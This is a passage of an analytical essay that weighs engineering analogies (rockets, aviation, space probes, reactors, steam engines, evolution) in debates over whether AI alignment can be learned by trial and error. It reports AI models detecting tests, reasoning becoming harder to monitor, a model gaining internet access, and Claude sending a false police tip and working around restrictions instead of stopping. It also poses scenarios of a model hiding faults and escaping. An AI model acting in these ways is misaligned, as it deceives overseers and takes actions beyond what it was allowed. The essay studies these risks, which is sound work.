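The dialogue suggests that AI researchers may be in the same position as Alfonso's engineers, who are competent and keep improving their machines but lack a concept they need for steering. Nothing in the engineers' daily work reveals this gap. They can make rockets fly higher without a theory of orbits, and their fins, which need air, work well until the rocket leaves the atmosphere.

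The first of these reasons clearly applies to AI, since developers have made systems far more capable without a theory of what goals training produces. It is much less certain that the second applies. Developers now shape a system's behaviour largely by having people, or other AI systems, judge its work. If this succeeds only while the judges can tell good work from bad, it might fail for a system whose work they can't evaluate, as fins stop working in space. Nobody knows whether that will happen, or whether better ways of judging will keep up with more capable systems.

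The dialogue isn't evidence about whether theory must come before construction, because Yudkowsky invented its world. Newton published his laws in 1687, centuries before anyone built a rocket that could reach space, so no real engineers have been in Alfonso's position. Yudkowsky could have written the same story whether or not AI research lacked a basic theory, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports neither possibility over the other. Someone with the opposite view could write about steam engines, which pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824.

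Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, agrees that the dialogue is not evidence. When an engineer wrote that he was on the side of the spaceplane designers, Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky was only trying to clarify his view with physics that readers already understand. The dialogue describes a kind of ignorance that AI researchers might have, but does not prove that they have it. Bensinger thinks readers should consider this possibility and then look for evidence. He objected only to people who would side with Alfonso even if we were in Beth's world, not to people who doubt that we are.

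The engineer also had a substantial objection, which was that mathematicians wouldn't need a full theory of gravity. He thought that once a few spaceplanes had reached orbit and missed the Moon, mathematicians could fit a curve to the results, relating the Moon's position to the direction of thrust. Bensinger doubted that basic research works this way, but something like it has happened before. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using combinations of circles, without knowing why they moved.

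Curve-fitting needs plenty of launches, though, and each has to be similar enough to the next to be informative. For AI, this would mean learning from systems that are slightly more capable than the last ones and applying the lessons to their successors. A sceptic about MIRI's research can reasonably say that this is a better use of time than studying imaginary cannonballs. A defender can reply that nobody has shown that lessons from a slightly clever system will apply to an extremely clever one. (Whether a first failure would leave anyone able to try again is a separate matter, which the comparison with space probes addresses.)

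Beth also makes a much stronger claim, that a plan with many plausible elements, which nobody can convincingly refute, has roughly a 0% chance of reaching the Moon. She gives even a plan that seems thoroughly understood only about an 85% chance. This may be true of Moon rockets, because a rocket can miss the Moon in so many ways, but neural networks show that it is not true of technology in general. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope points out that classical statistical theory led people to expect very large networks to memorize their training examples and do badly on anything new. The networks worked anyway, and theorists revised their assumptions afterwards. To apply Beth's rule to AI, we would need to know whether there are also so many ways to get an AI's goals wrong.

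### The Moon is a small part of the sky

Some people argue that giving an AI the goals its developers intend is like aiming a rocket at the Moon. The Moon takes up very little of the sky, so a rocket that nobody has aimed properly will miss it. Similarly, they argue, the intended goals are a tiny part of all the goals an AI could have, so we should expect developers to fail unless someone can explain how they will succeed.

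The claim about the Moon is easy to check. From a distance *d*, a disc of radius *r* covers about *r*²/4*d*² of all possible directions. The Moon's radius is 1,737 kilometres and it is about 384,400 kilometres away, so a straight path from Earth in a random direction has roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting it.

The odds are low because the Moon is small and every part of the sky is equally likely to be hit. The second condition holds for a person who fires at random, but training an AI is nothing like choosing a goal at random. Estimating the odds for AI therefore requires knowing what makes some goals more likely than others.

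Language models write sensible English nearly every time, even though it is a far smaller target among possible strings than the Moon is for a rocket. Using 26 letters and a space, you can make about 10¹⁴³ different strings of 100 characters. Even if 10⁵⁰ of these were sensible English, a random string would have a 1 in 10⁹³ chance of being one of them. Language models succeed because developers trained them on an enormous amount of English, and nobody needed a theory of grammar to predict that this would work.

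Pope makes a similar point about goals. He thinks the range of minds developers are likely to build is surprisingly small, because they use only the few kinds of learning process that work well and train their systems mainly on text that people wrote. Yudkowsky has said that it would be very hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that this is a poor test, because training works best for behaviour with many examples. There are hardly any examples of people copying strawberries, but there are many of people being helpful, keeping promises and caring about each other.

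He is right to reject a uniform distribution. But the success of language models at writing English doesn't show that they will have the right goals. Developers can see whether a sentence is English, so training can correct the ones that aren't. With goals, developers can observe only the resulting behaviour, and several goals may lead to the same behaviour in every situation that comes up in training. For instance, a system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to be rated highly might give identical answers until the second finds a way to get high ratings without helping.

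So the important distribution is over the goals that fit the training equally well, and it depends on which of them the training procedure tends to favour. Suppose that five goals fit and only one is intended. If the procedure strongly favours simple goals and the intended goal is the simplest, it might have a 90% chance of being learned. If a rival is simpler, it might have 5%. We can't assume 20% just because we counted five goals, and someone who divided up the possibilities differently could have counted three or fifty. Parts of the sky can be measured by the angle they take up, but goals have no such natural measure, just as properties have no natural unit when we count similarities.

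People also disagree about the size of the target. If an AI with unlimited power had to have exactly the right values, the target would be very small. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His broader approach is to control both an AI's motivations and its options well enough that people can use its labour. A system with few dangerous options can have somewhat wrong motivations without causing a catastrophe, so his target is larger, as long as the restrictions hold.

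The analogy with the Moon therefore provides very little evidence. A random shot misses because its possible directions are evenly spread, and we know that training has no such even spread. This difference critically weakens the simple version of the argument. Someone can repair the argument by giving a reason to think that training favours the wrong goals among those that fit, but then all the support comes from that reason and none from the analogy.

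MIRI's argument relied little on the small size of the target. As a benchmark, it suggested a program that would reliably get an extremely powerful computer to achieve something simple, such as making as much diamond as possible. It thought steering confidently in *any* chosen direction was harder than the further step of steering to one particular place. Someone who accepts this could think alignment is very hard even if half of all possible goals were harmless.

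### Twice as high on half the fuel

The remaining argument comes from a 2023 interview with Yudkowsky on the podcast *Bankless*. He said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that his mistake would help the optimists' case only if it made the problem easier. He argued that it isn't surprising to make a mistake when you build your first rocket, but it would be very surprising if the mistake made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel you thought was required".

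This is true of rockets because engineers choose each part to suit their assumptions about all the others. If one assumption is false, some part is probably wrong for its job, since there are many ways for a part to be wrong and few for it to be accidentally better than the one they designed. The same goes for any plan that needs several things to go right. Five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, have only about a 33% chance of all being true.

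Pope objects that Yudkowsky casts himself as the rocket's engineer when he is more like an outside commentator who says it will fail. An engineer who finds a mistake in her reasoning should become less confident that her rocket will fly. But if the commentator is wrong about how rockets work, we should usually think the rocket more likely to fly. An argument for disaster can rely on five assumptions as easily as a plan can, and if each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 33% chance of holding.

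Probability theory supports Pope here. Suppose Yudkowsky gives disaster a 90% chance and thinks he has a 50% chance of finding an error when he checks his arguments. If finding no error would raise his estimate to 95%, then finding one must lower it to 85%, because the two estimates must average 90%. He can't expect every possible result of checking to make him more pessimistic.

A reader of Pope's essay gave an example from spacecraft design. Someone assessing an early design might notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but not think of inventing better heat-resistant tiles, and so be too pessimistic. Another reader replied that people seldom solve a technical problem by accident, and that Edison didn't stumble on tungsten light-bulb filaments, which took decades more to adopt. But the example doesn't depend on an accident, because other engineers could invent the tiles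 on purpose after the pessimist made her forecast.

Favourable surprises also happen in machine learning. Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, could not have worked on the first try. Pope says that Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, got them working in less than a day. This is only one case, and it concerns making a system capable rather than giving it the right goals.

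A more defensible version of Yudkowsky's argument is that difficult projects usually turn out harder than the people running them expect. That may well be true, but finding out requires counting how often it happens across many projects rather than relying on one rocket.

### Doubling the fuel tanks

Pope also thinks that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from rocketry to be much use. A neural network usually still works, and often works better, if you double its size or the amount of training data, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks and changing nothing else would probably destroy the rocket. Developers can also swap some components of a network without ruining it.

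One reply is that the comparison is about steering. Nobody doubts that developers can build bigger networks, which are like more powerful engines. But a rocket would miss the Moon if you doubled its angle or the thrust in a course correction, unless it had a good way to correct errors. This reply answers the fuel-tank example, because a network that still works when its size changes may have the wrong goals.

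But defenders of Pope's view say that the exception for error correction covers training, which repeatedly compares a system's behaviour with what developers want and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. On this view, a small early mistake need not grow the way it would in an unpowered rocket. The limitation that affects the small-target argument also applies here. Training corrects only the errors that show up in the behaviour it scores, so a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons receives no correction.

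Pope prefers to compare alignment with raising children, since people are our only example of general intelligence with human values. His analogy needs the same scrutiny as Yudkowsky's. Children share much of their parents' biology, which may be part of why they come to share their values, and AI systems lack that biology. AI systems do learn from human language and behaviour, as children do. Whichever analogy we started with, we would have to study AI systems to find out how much this learning helps them acquire human values.

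### How well researchers understand trained systems

The best evidence on whether a theory is missing comes from attempts to understand existing systems. *Interpretability* researchers study what happens inside neural networks. For years, some hoped to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how these produce its behaviour.

Two leading teams have moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly, using experiments to measure progress. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work at Anthropic on a model that could tell when researchers were testing it. In that work, a simple method of altering the model's internal activity was more effective than complex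 ones.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This is partly because the team increasingly needs interpretability to catch and investigate misbehaviour in present systems. Even a partial understanding can help with such investigations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something about the activity. The method revealed cases in which Claude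 Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Some researchers still pursue the original goal. For a long time, many thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that ordinary flaws in the design of early models caused most of this confusion. At first, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that kind of model made sense. He finds that 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret after later design improvements, with no change in size or training data. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but he calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work impressive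 but notes that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

These results are only modest evidence about whether the theory Beth wanted is missing. Explaining every neuron is like explaining every pipe and valve in a rocket, whereas Beth wanted to know where rockets go. We might explain every neuron and still be unable to predict what goals a training run will produce, or we might be able to predict those goals without explaining every neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading teams have a 90% chance of turning away from complete explanations if a basic theory of alignment is missing, and a 70% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise the probability that the theory is missing from 50% to 56%.

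Developers often learn what their training has done only afterwards, which is more telling. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and says his team has put a lot of work into finding out why. If developers had a good theory of how training shapes goals, we would expect them to predict more of these failures. But even without such a theory, they get their systems to do what people ask most of the time. This is evidence against the view that training without such a theory almost always misses its target. It is weaker evidence against Beth's position, since she never denied that fins work in air.

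To distinguish her view from Alfonso's, we need to know whether methods of control stop working as systems become more capable. There is some evidence that a common method of oversight, reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning lets developers watch the model but not steer it, and Anthropic has responded by developing tools that inspect the model's internal activity. Alfonso would approve of replacing an instrument that no longer works, but he would need the replacement to be ready before the rocket leaves the atmosphere.

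## Aircraft and space probes: learning from failure

One alternative to developing a theory of AI first is to build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. Aircraft became safe that way, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to follow the same course, with developers learning from their mistakes as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare advanced AI to a space probe, which nobody can reach after launch. In their view, nobody would survive the most important mistake to learn from it.

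### LeCun's untested jet

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both worry much more than he does about losing control of AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview he gave as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that Yudkowsky imagines someone simply switching on a superintelligent system that is slightly wrong. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping the tests, and putting a thousand people on it, hoping it wouldn't blow up. He said that would be stupid and isn't how engineers work. He argued that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise and decades of fine tuning.

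Yann LeCun compared worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, in a post that appears in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He accepted that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but wrote that they "will not wipe out humanity". He still thought so in October 2026, when he told Fortune that he had no concerns about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards, and that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly.

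TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Society could bear these deaths because no single crash could kill more than a tiny fraction of the people who fly. The history of aviation is therefore good evidence that engineers can make a dangerous machine safe by correcting its failures, but it is no evidence that every failure of AI will be small enough to correct. LeCun assumes this last point when he compares AI to aviation, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny it.

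### How flying became safe

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, is a good example of the process LeCun has in mind. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline modified its other Comets, mainly to guard against fire, and resumed flights in March. In April a second one broke up. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal cracked. They concluded that ordinary flights had gradually weakened the fuselage.

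De Havilland had tested the Comet's fuselage for metal fatigue. The test fuselage lasted about 16,000 simulated flights, but the two aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,300 and 900. Before the test, the company had put the fuselage under extra pressure, which accidentally strengthened the metal. The engineers were competent and their test was careful, but it differed from real flight in a way they did not recognise until two crashes had killed 56 people. They then corrected the design, and in 1958 a new version of the Comet began the first transatlantic jet passenger service.

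The insurer Allianz has put the rate for US airlines at about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, and under two per million ten years later. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated the later risk to passengers worldwide in 2024:

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
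| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) reports an even larger improvement, an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Measuring by distance slightly overstates the improvement, because flights have become longer and most fatal accidents happen near take-off or landing, but the risk per flight has also fallen greatly.

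The same paper gives much of the credit to a shared database of accidents and "incidents", which are failures that stop short of serious harm. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns someone. Experts investigate both, and they look at human error as well as the machinery. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that airlines, regulators and investigators are separate bodies. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The paper also cites a proposal to improve the European Union's rules on AI incidents by separating reports from legal liability, as aviation does.

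Even in aviation these arrangements often came late. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses a saying among safety engineers, "checklists are written in blood", to make the point that people often enforce precautions only after a disaster. The arrangements can also fail. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) calls aerospace's safety record remarkable and credits many years of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and governments, but cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a sign that safety work is never finished. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another five months later, both because the same software had pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

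AI has only some of what made flying safe:

| In aviation | In AI |
|---|---|
| Society can survive any accident | True so far, and disputed for future systems |
| A crash is obvious within hours | Some failures go unnoticed for months |
| Independent experts investigate | Companies mostly investigate themselves |
| Airlines and manufacturers share detailed reports | Volunteers collect reports, largely from the news |
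| Regulators can ground a type of aircraft | Rules are new and vary between countries |
| Air and metal obey the same laws every year | Each generation of systems can behave differently from the last |

People could supply much of what AI lacks compared with aviation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes AI incident databases modeled on aviation's. One entry concerns a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. These databases cover many industries and have no investigators. A government could create an investigative body, as governments did for air crashes. But no government can decide how large the worst accident will be, or whether one generation of AI will resemble the next.

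### Probes that nobody can repair

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues for the other analogy, comparing artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a space probe. His first example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers knew they could not visit it to make repairs, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which turned away and left the lander unable to receive a correction. Yudkowsky argues that a method of repair does not make a probe any nearer, just as wings do not make an aeroplane weightless, and that the method works only until something breaks it.

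His second example is Mars Observer, which went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, had experience of earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

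NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, for a much simpler reason. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin gave the effect of each thruster firing in pound-force seconds, but NASA's navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds, which are about 4.45 times smaller. The error built up over nine months. In September 1999 the orbiter, which was meant to stay more than 200 kilometres above Mars, came within about 57 kilometres of the surface, and the atmosphere destroyed it. Some navigators had noticed that their figures did not agree, but they raised this informally and nobody followed it up. Better reporting, like that used by airlines, might have saved the spacecraft.

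These losses look different alongside the missions that worked. The first six spacecraft that anyone launched towards Mars all failed. Counting only its main spacecraft, NASA's record is as follows:

| Launched | Spacecraft | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1975 | 8 | 6 |
| 1992–1999 | 5 | 2 |
| 2001–2020 | 9 | 9 |

Yudkowsky accepts that probes succeed more often than not, and credits this to the extreme caution of the people who build them. His examples are still selective. Viking 1 was one of the successes, since it operated for six years when its engineers had planned for 90 days. Engineers have also repaired probes from much further away. In 2024 they fixed Voyager 1, which was sending back unreadable data from 24 billion kilometres away, by moving its software out of a damaged memory chip.

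The table also shows that NASA learned from its losses. Each probe had only one chance, but NASA could try again with another because losing a probe cost money and harmed no one on Earth. SpaceX learned from failure in the same way. It destroyed several boosters while trying to land them, first succeeded in December 2015, and has since landed boosters hundreds of times. The record of spaceflight therefore supports both LeCun's view of how engineers improve and Yudkowsky's view that a single attempt at something new is risky. Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI also requires the premise that humanity, like each probe, has only one chance.

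### Rehearsing for the Moon

Sometimes a first attempt works even when failure would be fatal. Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people on the Moon, and it succeeded in July 1969 after years of rehearsal. Five robotic Surveyor craft had already landed. Apollo 8 took a crew around the Moon, Apollo 9 tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface without landing. Rehearsals were dangerous too, and in January 1967 a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts.

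A rehearsal probably saved the Apollo 11 landing. Less than two weeks before launch, trainers set off a computer alarm in a simulation, and the flight controllers wrongly abandoned the practice landing. They then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore. When similar alarms went off during the real descent, the controllers told the crew to continue.

Apollo 11 shows that people can get something difficult and deadly right the first time, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, they write that engineers occasionally manage it when they have strong theories and understand what they are doing, and that AI developers lack both. NASA's rehearsals were informative because the lander was the same machine each time, its engineers understood gravity and vacuum, and a lander does not behave differently in a rehearsal. An AI might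 behave differently in a test, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

### Fermi's pile of bricks

The chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about space probes also discusses nuclear reactors, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's website, expands on this. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. They had no containment building, and one control rod was a plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the experiment went well because Fermi understood it.

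When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Below 1, the reaction dies away. Above 1, it grows exponentially, but the growth is slow when the factor is only just above 1, because about 0.65% of the neutrons appear only after a delay of seconds or more. Above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without those delayed neutrons, and it can destroy the reactor before anyone can respond. Fermi took the factor to 1.0006. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of 2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000. He had predicted that it would keep climbing, and he shut the reactor down.

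By analogy, small AI systems may be useful and harmless until they pass some threshold, and the margin beyond it may be very narrow. Someone who knew only that bigger piles of bricks had been warmer and more profitable would have no warning. Even experts miss things. Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, had about three times the expected yield because the bomb's designers wrongly thought that one form of lithium in it was inert.

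The reactor is a more useful comparison than the probes because it shows what makes tests on weaker systems informative, though Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced. Fermi's team had built a long series of smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction. As they stacked up the final pile, they measured the neutrons and predicted roughly which layer of bricks would start a sustained reaction. They could learn about a dangerous pile from safe ones because they had a theory that connected the two. Whether AI developers need a theory as good as Fermi's depends on how much dangerous systems will differ from safe ones, and we can't learn that from the reactor.

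Chernobyl complicates the lesson about understanding. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one reader wrote that at least two people had described in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode in almost exactly the circumstances of 1986. The authorities thought a technical solution was too expensive, so they prohibited those circumstances in the manual. But the control system did not display the number operators needed to follow this rule. If this is correct, somebody understood the danger, and the disaster happened because that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it.

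This is a reason to take seriously David Robinson's argument that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He left the company and made this argument in *The Atlantic*, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that inspectors and handbooks are of little use if nobody knows what is happening inside the reactor. That is true, but Chernobyl suggests that operators who do understand a reactor still need those safeguards for their knowledge to do much good.

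### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when no AI could kill everyone *Before*, and the period when one or more could do so *After*. Developers can safely test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. They give the example of a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. If you tested him first by making him pretend dictator of your town, he would know that the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

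Other writers call the crossing from one period to the other the *first critical try*. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, defines a version of it as the first time that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He also asks whether such a time has to come, since it may not if people always limit what AIs can do.

LeCun's method can work for AI only if people notice the failures of weaker systems, survive them, and learn lessons that also apply to stronger systems. Nobody in this debate expects failures of today's systems to kill everyone, and the main disagreement is about how much people can learn from them. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". The researcher Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good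 at it, which would give developers chances to practise dealing with deception.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers answered that he denies only that developers will learn *enough*. Suppose that a new design has twenty serious faults, and that tests on weaker systems reveal each fault with a probability of 95%. On average, one fault remains. In an airliner, it would cause a crash, and investigators would find it. If a single remaining fault is fatal to everyone, the chance of surviving is the chance that the tests caught all twenty, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With tests that catch 99% of faults, it would be 82%. I made up these numbers to illustrate how the same tests could be good enough for aviation but not for superintelligence.

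Yudkowsky adds that a long project can depend on a single outcome even if most of its parts allow retries. A company can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to survive. France could lose many soldiers without losing the war, but when Germany bypassed France's main fortifications in 1940, the country fell before it could build better ones. As another reader pointed out, though, Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded, so having a single attempt does not by itself make failure likely, even though it makes failure permanent.

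The book's image of a ladder in the dark has a similar limit. AI companies climb the ladder, and each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone. The climbers learn nothing about the top rung from the lower ones because the book describes the ladder that way, but people disagree about whether weaker AI systems are equally uninformative about stronger ones.

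### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier argues that the claim about having one shot assumes, without saying so, that AI will leap from well below human ability to far above it. Today's systems would then have little in common with the one that matters. She thinks we will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She notes that the book hardly defends the idea of a sudden leap, and that AI has spent much longer between the level of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein than Yudkowsky once predicted.

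Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on a sudden leap. The reason, according to a comment in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, is that moving continuously from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them". Two examples of continuous movement are the German battalions that crossed the French border one at a time and Mars Observer's smooth journey to Mars.

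Each side is partly right. However gradual progress is, some system will be the first that could take over, if any ever can, and nobody will have tested a system in that position. But gradual progress makes the last safe system more similar to the first dangerous one, so tests on it should be more informative. It also gives people more time. A reader with an interest in control theory suggested comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast its controllers can correct it, which seems a better question than whether progress is continuous. France failed that test although nothing jumped. (How often technologies do jump is a matter for historical data.)

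Some people trust that humans will notice the danger and stop. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once suggested that people would see an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it would be too late to intervene against a superintelligence, which could copy itself or threaten people who tried to shut it down. They find it more promising to intervene before anyone builds one, but people would have to recognise dangerous abilities in advance and companies would have to cooperate. They point out that no leading lab joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

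### A steam engine with one try

In 2026 Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, made a similar argument using the steam engine. Some researchers use a scale of how difficult alignment might be, with building a steam engine as one of the easier levels. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said he expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Dickens disagrees because he thinks even an easy problem is dangerous if developers have to solve it on the first try.

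Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. The vehicle had no brakes, which pumps don't need, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks his readers to imagine that it is 1765 and they must build such a vehicle, knowing that they will die if they make a mistake. He asks whether studying every existing pump would lead them to think of brakes.

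He then describes two ways the same thing could happen with AI. In one, a developer successfully aligns a system that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, then uses the same methods on its successor. The methods fail in a way that a little tinkering would fix, but the new system hides the fault and escapes before anyone can fix it. In the other, a developer knows how to align the system but skips the work to beat a competitor. Dickens guesses that misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction even if alignment is easy and methods that work on weak systems also work on strong ones.

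His example separates how hard a problem is from how many attempts people will get at it, which are often confused. In a real case from machine learning, most neural networks for decades passed their signals through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually found that a far simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works much better. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that developers will make the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will have had time to find the simple solutions.

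But Dickens added the one-attempt limit himself. Real steam engines had no such limit, so his example is not evidence that AI has one. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers and governments responded with better designs, inspections and codes, much as LeCun would expect.

### Two failures in 2026

Recent AI failures provide some evidence about whether developers notice and learn from mistakes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains these models without live internet access and has them continually test the barriers that contain them. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

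This resembles aviation practice, in that OpenAI noticed a failure that did little harm, stopped, and changed its procedures. The pause is also some evidence against the fear that labs will never pause. But it lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when to start again, a decision that aircraft manufacturers don't make by themselves.

The other failure took two months to detect and report. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam and seems to have done little damage, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic described this and similar cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet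 access for all its internal evaluations.

Failures of AI systems can be much less visible than a plane crash, which an airline would not take two months to discover. Developers who release new models every few months may therefore build the next one before they learn what the last one did. In this case a fairly weak model went unnoticed, and no one has reported that it tried to hide. A stronger model that did try would presumably be harder to catch.

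People also disagree about what the lesson is. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames the year's incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely). If he is right, developers should build better sandboxes. But Anthropic found that in most of its cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which suggests a problem with the model as well. Both explanations can be true, since accidents usually have several causes. After a plane crash, independent investigators would establish how much each cause contributed.

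These failures were survivable, but that is hardly evidence for either analogy, because LeCun and Yudkowsky would both have predicted it of present systems. The delay in Philadelphia is evidence that AI companies do not yet have the monitoring that LeCun's comparison requires, though they could improve it. How well the repairs hold up will be better evidence. If the new restrictions also work on much more capable models, lessons from weaker systems will have carried over to stronger ones at least once. If each generation of models finds a new way around them, the comparison with Viking 1 will look stronger, since its engineers had also planned for repairs.

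## Evolution and the goals of trained systems

Developers can repair only the failures they notice, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a system can behave well while having the wrong goals. They think those goals will matter once the system is powerful enough to act on them. They argue mainly from human evolution, in their book's chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For".

### The argument, premise by premise

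An organism's *inclusive genetic fitness* is its success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. Your sister's children count for half as much as your own, because she has a one-half chance of sharing any rare gene of yours. So a gene that led you to have one fewer child but help her have three more would spread, since 3 × ½ is more than 1. Hardly anyone thinks like this when choosing food or a partner. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people have known about natural selection for less than two centuries, and that inclusive fitness is an even subtler idea.

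The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans who mostly want other things, such as sweet food and sex.
3. Acting on these wants usually raised our ancestors' fitness, but in modern surroundings it often doesn't, because people have contraception and artificial sweeteners.
4. Training an AI is a similar search. It favours changes to the weights that improve a score, as selection favours genes that improve fitness.

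People who compare training to evolution conclude that an AI may develop goals other than the ones its developers trained it for, and that nobody may notice until its surroundings change.

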